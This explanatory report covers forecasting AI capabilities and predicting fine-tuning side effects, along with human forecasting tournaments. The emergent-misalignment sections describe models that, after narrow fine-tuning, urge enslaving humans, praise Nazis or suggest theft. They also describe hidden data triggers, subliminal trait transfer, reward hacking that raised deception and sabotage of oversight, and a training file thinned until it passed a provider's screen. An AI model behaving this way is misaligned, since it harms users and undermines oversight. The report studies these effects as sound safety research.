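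The other way is to predict from a model's release date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict its general ability score, and that score to predict the benchmark result. Its typical error was 8 points, compared with 12 for a direct forecast from compute. Release date probably works because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger budgets.

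For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues replaced the ability score with ratings from users who compare chatbots' answers, because these are available for nearly all leading models. They predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best available set-up. This gap is larger than most of the forecasting errors in this field, and a similar one was already in the data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. A forecast based on the date also applies to whichever model is best at the time. It gives the same answer for every training plan, so a developer can't use it to predict the effect of changing the objective or data.

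## Predicting what fine-tuning will change beyond its target

Fine-tuning usually has a narrow purpose, such as making a model better at writing code, but it can also change unrelated behaviour. Several experiments have shown why reading the training data is not enough to predict these changes, even though fine-tuning datasets often contain only a few thousand examples and a developer could in principle read them all. Researchers have since built tools that try to predict the changes in other ways.

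### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and other researchers reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example a user, apparently a novice, asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When they asked for three thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the results, Evans (2025) said the model also gave dangerous advice and often expressed admiration for the Nazis. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment to mean that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

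"Emergent Misalignment" compares several training datasets to find why fine-tuning on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned. Training on secure code caused no misalignment. Training on insecure code mostly caused none either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The insecure code was equally flawed whether or not the user had asked for it, so a forecaster who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to accept them.

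Misaligned answers were a minority. *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, an account by one of the discoverers, gives a rate of about 5% for the question about humans and AI. Rates have been higher with other datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data, and between 27% and 35% of their answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned.

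Fine-tuning can also produce misaligned answers when the data isn't malicious. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences, aesthetic in one dataset and scatological in the other. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment that used deliberately bad code. Small differences between these rates mean little because they come from different models and graders.

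Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed quick money to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so removing the worst-looking examples from a dataset might not help much. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

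Evans thinks this happens because fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. A malicious assistant is much more likely than an honest one to slip a security flaw into a beginner's program. An assistant that was malicious only when writing Python would fit the training examples just as well, but that character is rare in the text the model learned from. Suppose that text makes a generally malicious character 100 times more probable than one that is malicious only in Python. Both would write the insecure code, so the examples don't change those odds, and the model learns to be malicious in general.

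Wang and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-4o. They identified an internal feature that is active when the model processes text about toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

### Whether anyone expected it

The researchers found the effect by accident. They wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code could describe what it had learned. OpenAI's automatic screening rejected their training file, so one of them removed the most suspicious examples until the file passed. This researcher then happened to ask the resulting model how well it was aligned with human values, and it rated itself surprisingly low.

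The researchers could easily have missed the effect. It is very weak with 2,000 examples, so a slightly stricter screening system might have hidden it. If 5% of answers are misaligned, someone who asks the question ten times has only a 40% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

Before publishing the emergent misalignment result, Owain Evans's team asked AI safety researchers who had not heard about it to rate how surprising various experimental outcomes would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they rated the real outcomes "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans cited the survey when people claimed on social media that the result was obvious, as *On Emergent Misalignment* records. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal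 learning*, he called the survey "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

The survey is useful evidence because the respondents answered without hindsight. However, they rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score from their answers. They also had an easier task than a real forecaster, because the team already knew what had happened and could put it on the list, while a developer planning the same training run would have had to think of the question first.

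### What the effect depends on

Emergent misalignment is a known effect, but it still isn't easy to predict in a new case, partly because it depends on the model. Evans reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and a much smaller one in weaker models trained on the insecure code. Evans suggests that a weaker model may not understand why the code is harmful to the user. A replication attempt cited by *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. A developer who first tried a dataset on a small model could therefore have seen nothing wrong.

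Small details of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, mainly because of a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Similar training can also have different results in different laboratories. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model did become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in some of its coding environments during otherwise realistic reinforcement learning.

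Even after training, the change can be hard to detect. Evans's group trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few fish and seafood recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An ordinary safety test would have missed this misalignment, making a correct forecast of it look wrong.

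Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varies from one test question to the next. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted this variation from a model's internal activity on each question before the fine-tuning.

### Data that looks harmless

Emergent misalignment usually starts from examples that an expert would recognise as bad, but in other experiments no single example looks wrong. Evans's group trained a model on 90 facts about Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner's music, that included neither his name nor anything about politics. Each fact is true of many people, and only the combination identifies Hitler. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and express his political views.

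The group found a milder case by accident while working on something else. After training on about 200 bird names that were common in the 19th century but not today, a model behaved as if it were living in that century. When asked for a recent invention, it might mention the electric telegraph. Only some models did this, and the researchers are still trying to find out why.

In subliminal learning, a reader would notice nothing unusual even in the whole dataset. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that might be linked to owls and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time.

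The transfer worked between a teacher and student that came from the same original model, but not between, say, a GPT model and a Llama model. This suggests the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls, since such a message would probably affect a different model too. Evans's explanation is that a network's preferences and the numbers it produces depend on the same parameters, so training the student to produce numbers like the teacher's also moves its preferences towards the teacher's.

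*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. Under either explanation, the same file of numbers can be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, so nobody could predict the outcome from the file alone.

### Forecasts from a model that reads the data

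*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the problem into a benchmark with more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or resisting shutdown. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that misbehaviour more common.

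The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on combinations of 32 datasets. Ten datasets each contained a subtle form of one misbehaviour in one field, such as overconfident predictions about finance. Six contained accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 came from two real collections of training data, and most of these 16 had bad examples mixed in.

They tested each model before and after training on 200 multiple-choice questions for each misbehaviour. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer praises the plan. An increase in a misbehaviour counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model.

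The researchers tested their forecasting method on the five strongest models and nine datasets, none of which they had used to fit it. The misbehaviour became more common in 95 of the 426 cases (22%).

The main measure is AUROC, which shows how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a case picked at random from the 95 in which misbehaviour increased than to one picked at random from the 331 in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

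The researchers first gave 17 leading language models a description of the case and 100 training examples, and asked for a probability. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so most did little better than guessing. The models due for fine-tuning scored 0.45 when they forecast the effects on themselves, but they were also weaker than the leading models.

The researchers then built a forecaster from four measurements:

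- how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages this misbehaviour
- how strongly the dataset encourages whichever misbehaviour it encourages most
- how often the model already chooses the bad answers before training

For the second and third, one language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another reads the report with a sample of the data and gives a score for each misbehaviour. A formula combines the four numbers:

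probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −1.97 + 0.96 × (past frequency) − 0.50 × (this misbehaviour) + 2.40 × (strongest misbehaviour) − 0.19 × (existing rate)

Each measurement is given in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the probability is 12%. If both scores for the dataset are one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%, and if both are one below, it falls to 2%. The two dataset scores nearly always rise and fall together, which may explain the unexpected negative weight on the second measurement. Leaving that measurement out hardly changes the results.

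| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 22% for every case | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| Past frequency of the misbehaviour | 0.71 | 0.153 |
| Past frequency and the model's existing rate | 0.74 | 0.148 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four measurements | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| The formula with all four measurements | 0.80 | 0.134 |

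The formula's Brier score is 23% better than that of always predicting 22%. Predicting each misbehaviour's past frequency, without reading the data, achieves about half of this improvement. Given the same four measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that always predicting 22% would have scored better.

Reading the data lets a forecaster compare datasets, which a developer needs to do when deciding what to train on. The past frequency of sycophancy is the same for every dataset, so it can't show which one will make a model sycophantic. When datasets are compared on a single misbehaviour, past frequency alone scores 0.50 and the forecaster that also reads the data scores 0.80.

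The formula is much weaker at predicting how a particular model will react. Its only input that differs between models is the existing rate of bad answers, which has little weight. In the training cases, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular combinations of model and dataset, though some of that was noise. Chen and colleagues describe their method as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

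The researchers also tested whether the forecasts identify the right examples to remove. They used the forecasts to filter 1,000 ordinary conversations, which removed 244 and reduced the misbehaviour that training added. But for GPT-4.1, removing 244 at random reduced it more. In long simulated conversations, the benefit of filtering was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers deliberately made 10% of the data sycophantic, filtering reduced the added misbehaviour by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

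This was a held-out test on existing results rather than a prediction registered in advance, but it was demanding because it used both stronger models and new datasets. It covered fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time and did not include reinforcement learning. It measured changes in multiple-choice answers, which may not match what a model does in conversation.

### Passing the data through the untrained model

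Subliminal learning is a hard case for any method that relies on reading. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects from the model's own internal response to the data. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the text so far. Their method has three steps:

1. Run every training example through the untrained model and average the hidden states at the last token.
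2. Ask the model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add a multiple of that average to its hidden states while it answers.
3. Count how often the answer contains the suspected preference.

For each layer, the second step is

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × average hidden state of the data

where α sets the strength of the injection. None of the model's parameters change. On Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning the model.

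The researchers used four datasets, each of which pushes a model towards one target (pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) without appearing to mention it. GPT-4o read the data and detected none of the targets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
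| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third gets the direction right but misses nearly all of a very large change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%, so training itself seems to have removed that preference. The mean absolute error over the four forecasts is 40.5 points, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change.

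Even the good forecasts depended on knowing how the trained model turned out, because the researchers tried injection strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In a separate test with eight examples from the Reagan data, the forecast was 15.4% at a strength of 1, 21.0% at 2 and 2.4% at 3, where the output started to become nonsense. A developer who hadn't yet trained the model would have no way to choose between these forecasts.

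Results were similar for Qwen2.5-32B, where the method predicted a panda rate of 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%. The researchers also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on four datasets of instructions and code. The average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change.

The method shows that a model's internal response to data can contain a signal that people reading the data miss, and it often correctly predicts the direction of a change. But *Where Do LLM Values Come From* points out that someone has to name the behaviour first. To find the panda preference, a tester must think to ask about animals.

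### Forecasting the effects of preference training

In preference training, a common form of post-training, each example contains two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result about the best possible outcome of such training:

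new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If β is 0.5 and one response earns 1 more unit of reward than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The reward is a single number, so it includes anything the preferred responses happen to have in common. For example, if they tend to contain more links, training rewards links.

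To find such patterns before training, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran both responses in each pair through the model, recorded which groups of features were more active in the preferred one, and predicted that training would strengthen those groups. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and measured the changes.

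Predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. These changes are harder to predict because a typical group of prompts makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

The analysis showed that many of the preferred responses complied with unsafe requests, often because the user presented them as fiction. The researchers predicted that training would weaken the model's refusals, and a safety test confirmed this. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, describes other findings. One group of examples taught the model to write enthusiastically about people whose flatulence kills fish in a pond, a behavior few people would think to test for. Another group taught it to add links to responses on sensitive topics,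 and after training the links were almost always invented.

This method therefore comes closer than the others to detecting changes that nobody has listed. The forecaster only has to recognise a behaviour in a ranked list of concepts, not name it in advance. However, Goodfire sells a tool based on the method. Its team also reports that it expected training to make the model more sycophantic overall, but tests showed almost no overall change. Sycophancy had increased only in a few contexts, such as replies to nonsensical theories about physics.

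A high R² also doesn't mean the method can predict how often a behaviour will occur. In a separate check, the researchers rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in both the fine-tuning and preference data to mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated questions. The researchers could detect the goblins in the data, but the share of affected examples was a poor guide to the size of the effect.

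The R² figures are also limited because the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, whereas the insecure-code experiment raised the question of how training on one kind of prompt would affect answers to a completely different kind.

A forecast can also be accurate for a simpler reason than it seems. A project listed by MATS, a research training programme, used a preference dataset to predict how the values expressed by Olmo, an open model, would change. The predictions worked to some extent, but most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, so the method had probably detected that rather than a deeper change in values.

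### Skills that training was not aimed at

These tools forecast how a model will behave, but developers also want to know which skills will improve. This matters most for reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which developers hope will improve reasoning in general.

OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, was far better than GPT-4 at decoding ciphers. This is encouraging but only suggestive evidence of transfer, because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI hasn't said whether the training problems included ciphers.

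Cheng and colleagues' reinforcement learning curves come from a more controlled experiment, but they were less reliable outside mathematics and required results from early in the run. Neither case shows that anyone could have predicted before training which other skills would improve, or by how much.

The formula for preference training, which also applies to other kinds of reward, gives the optimal response probabilities only for prompts that appear in training. This is part of why changes in other subjects are hard to predict. Training never calculates a reward for prompts from those subjects, so the formula doesn't determine how the model will respond to them. Any change in those responses comes from parameters that the subjects share with the training problems, and no one can identify those parameters from the reward or the problems themselves.

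Before training, a developer could measure how often the model already shows a useful habit, such as testing an answer before giving it, in each untrained subject. Combined with the formula, this could help rule out large gains in some of them. Suppose training makes the odds of the habit 20 times higher, and that this carries over fully to other subjects. Where the model already tests its answers in 10% of attempts, the rate would rise to 69%. Where it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the rate would rise only to 0.2%. Bhalla and colleagues make a similar point about traits, arguing that preference training can hardly teach one that the model almost never shows beforehand without damaging its other abilities. The measurement wouldn't show whether the habit will carry over to the remaining subjects.

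## How accurate human forecasters have been

People also use judgement to forecast AI progress. Since 2016, researchers and tournament organisers have asked thousands of AI specialists, forecasters and members of the public what AI will be able to do and when. Many of these recorded predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### What the questions ask

Forecasters are typically asked what the best score on a benchmark will be at the end of the next year. The question covers whichever model is best on that date, whereas McAleese's forecast of GPT-4 concerned a single model. The answer depends on technical progress, how much companies spend, and when they publish results. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems on which the previous best score was 2%. If OpenAI had waited two weeks, the best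 score at the end of 2024 would have been 2%, although the technology would have been the same.

A benchmark's top score also depends on which models someone has tested. Gemini 3 Pro had the top score at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, with 1.13. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had evaluated them.

Organisers usually combine forecasts by taking the median, which a few extreme answers can't shift much. If five people forecast 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 95%, the median is 40% and the mean is 50%.

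Dates are harder to combine. A researcher can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens within 20 years. The two questions should produce consistent answers but don't. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would match people at almost all paid work. Respondents who named years for given probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities for given years. Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and taking the median of each of the curve's two parameters. The pooled curve reached 50% in 2060. Fitting these curves meant assuming that the event would happen eventually, which some respondents may not have believed.

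For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score measures accuracy. For numerical questions, forecasters often spread probability over a range of values, and the log score compares this with an even spread:

log score = log(f / u)

Here f is the probability density the forecaster gave to the value that occurred, and u is the density of an even spread over the whole range. Suppose the range is 0% to 100% and the result is 43%. A forecaster who put 30% of their probability evenly between 40% and 50% gets a positive score, because an even spread over the whole range puts only 10% there. A forecaster who put 5% there gets a negative score and would have scored higher with the even spread.

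### The first tournaments

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) found that the site's pooled forecasts had done only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the numerical questions Metaculus had resolved.

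The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the computing questions had little to do with AI, such as those about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast the best scores in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on MMLU. Forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

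### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest early test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They had to explain their reasoning and try to persuade each other, and they could revise their forecasts until October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

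By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four of them, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
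| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The same general improvement in language models drove all four results, so the underestimates are closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

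The participants were cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Experts expected it to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. However, the typical participant did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Those rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

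The median of the pooled forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than the trend rule.

### The survey for 2025

A group that followed AI closely did much better over one year. AI Digest, an online publication, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter around the end of 2024 and asked them to forecast the year ahead. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

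| Benchmark | Best score after o3's announcement | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (expert reference solution = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the mean absolute error was 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. The forecasters therefore predicted most of the improvement, which is a good result for a year when some scores more than doubled.

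The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because about two-thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI announced o3's result. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that the earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024. The later participants started from o3's score of 24% and had to predict only the remaining 17-point increase.

Participants in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters. The biggest miss was on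 chemical, biological and similar weapons, because many participants didn't expect models to give useful help to people with only basic training. They had argued that models wouldn't invent truly new biological threats, which was right as far as Epoch AI knows.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks computer scientists, economists and people in the technology industry for forecasts every month, and compares their answers with forecasts from superforecasters and the public. The panel aims to map what these groups believe about AI and why, according to its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

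Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the panel, has compared many forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Todd reports predicting a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Models reached about 40% by the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's figure of 40.7%, and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in every group. The best model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

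Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, so its members had at least seven months more information than the AI Digest participants. Yet most LEAP members expected a FrontierMath score below 32% at the end of 2026, while the AI Digest participants had forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons for the end of 2026 were also out of date by about the time the survey closed. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. Participants predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd writes that models reached 3 hours in April. METR added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its results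 only on May 8, so Todd's date is presumably that of the model's release.

### A major open problem in mathematics

AI researchers made the largest error. In late 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences for its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054. One example of such a problem was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

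In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed at a point in a finite time. 新智元's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, reports that around 10,000 agents worked in parallel and found the answer about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours checking the proof line by line in Lean, a proof-checking language.

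The date of the result depended on OpenAI's decision to try the problem as well as on the model's ability. OpenAI had started training the model only on August 28, and tried it on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour on September 1 that someone else had solved two of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost at roughly $10 million. A researcher answering in 2024 would have had to guess both how good models would become and whether a company would spend that much on one problem. But uncertainty about spending can't account for an error of 28 years. In October OpenAI published solutions to many more open problems, and mathematicians' comments in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) show how unexpected they were. Tim Santens said he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

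Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have called an AI solving a Millennium problem a clear sign that it was time to panic, but they thought this was a distant prospect. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was an exception, predicting in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

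Earlier surveys gave reasons to distrust such distant dates. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. When Zhang and colleagues asked again three years later, the forecast was 2034. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found one year before. A forecast that moves by 13 years in one year is imprecise, though the direction of the change was informative.

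### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters made the opposite mistake. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superhuman AI during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but each thought it more likely than not that this would take longer. Progress could therefore be somewhat slower than in the scenario and still match their forecasts.

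In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares its own scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates how fast each measurable quantity moved relative to the scenario, and puts the overall pace at about 65%. At that pace, a change that the scenario places 12 months after publication takes about 18 months. Progress was slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had a score of 85% by mid-2025 but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

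The 65% figure comes from averaging within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then across categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which the authors consider less informative about when AI will gain particular abilities. Their published graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as the curve their model actually implied.

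In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revised the pace to between 70% and 90%. By November they thought reality was ahead of the scenario in one respect, which was how much AI was speeding up progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model, which was less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up.

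On other measures, AI progress is still far behind the AI 2027 scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's figures on the internal research tasks their models complete. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by AI 2027 are more than 100 times as long as those either company reports. The comparison shows that a forecast can predict progress too early on one measure of ability and too late on another. It doesn't show that METR's time horizons are wrong, because real research tasks are messier than the ones METR uses.

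Several company leaders also named dates that passed without the predicted result. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that this hadn't happened by September. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts that prediction as a miss, along with Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, but the site picks the most prominent predictions it can find, so its results don't show how often company leaders are right. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that when they predict something within six months, readers should expect it in six to 18.

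### Why the forecasts were wrong

Many forecasters saw an old, slow trend and a new, faster one, and predicted something in between. Todd did so in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Suppose the time horizon is 5 hours and doubled every 7 months for years, but has recently doubled every 4. After another year, it would be 16 hours on the old trend and 40 on the new one. A forecast of 28 hours, the average, will be wrong by 12 whichever trend continues. A forecaster who is unsure would do better to say that 16 and 40 are both plausible than to give 28 with a narrow range around it.

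Cotra faced this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of the year, and Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. That judgement may have been too harsh, since the best public model in November had a horizon of 27 hours, not far above the forecast, though that figure comes from harder tasks.

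The shape of benchmark curves causes a different error. Todd admits having treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The quantity that grows steadily is the odds of success,

odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the score as a fraction. FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The table extends its trend up to the end of 2025 by another nine months, first as a straight line and then with the odds growing at a constant rate.

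| Start of the trend | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Best score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, before o3 (2%) | 67% | 89% | 94% |
| December 2024, after o3 (24%) | 53% | 55% | 94% |

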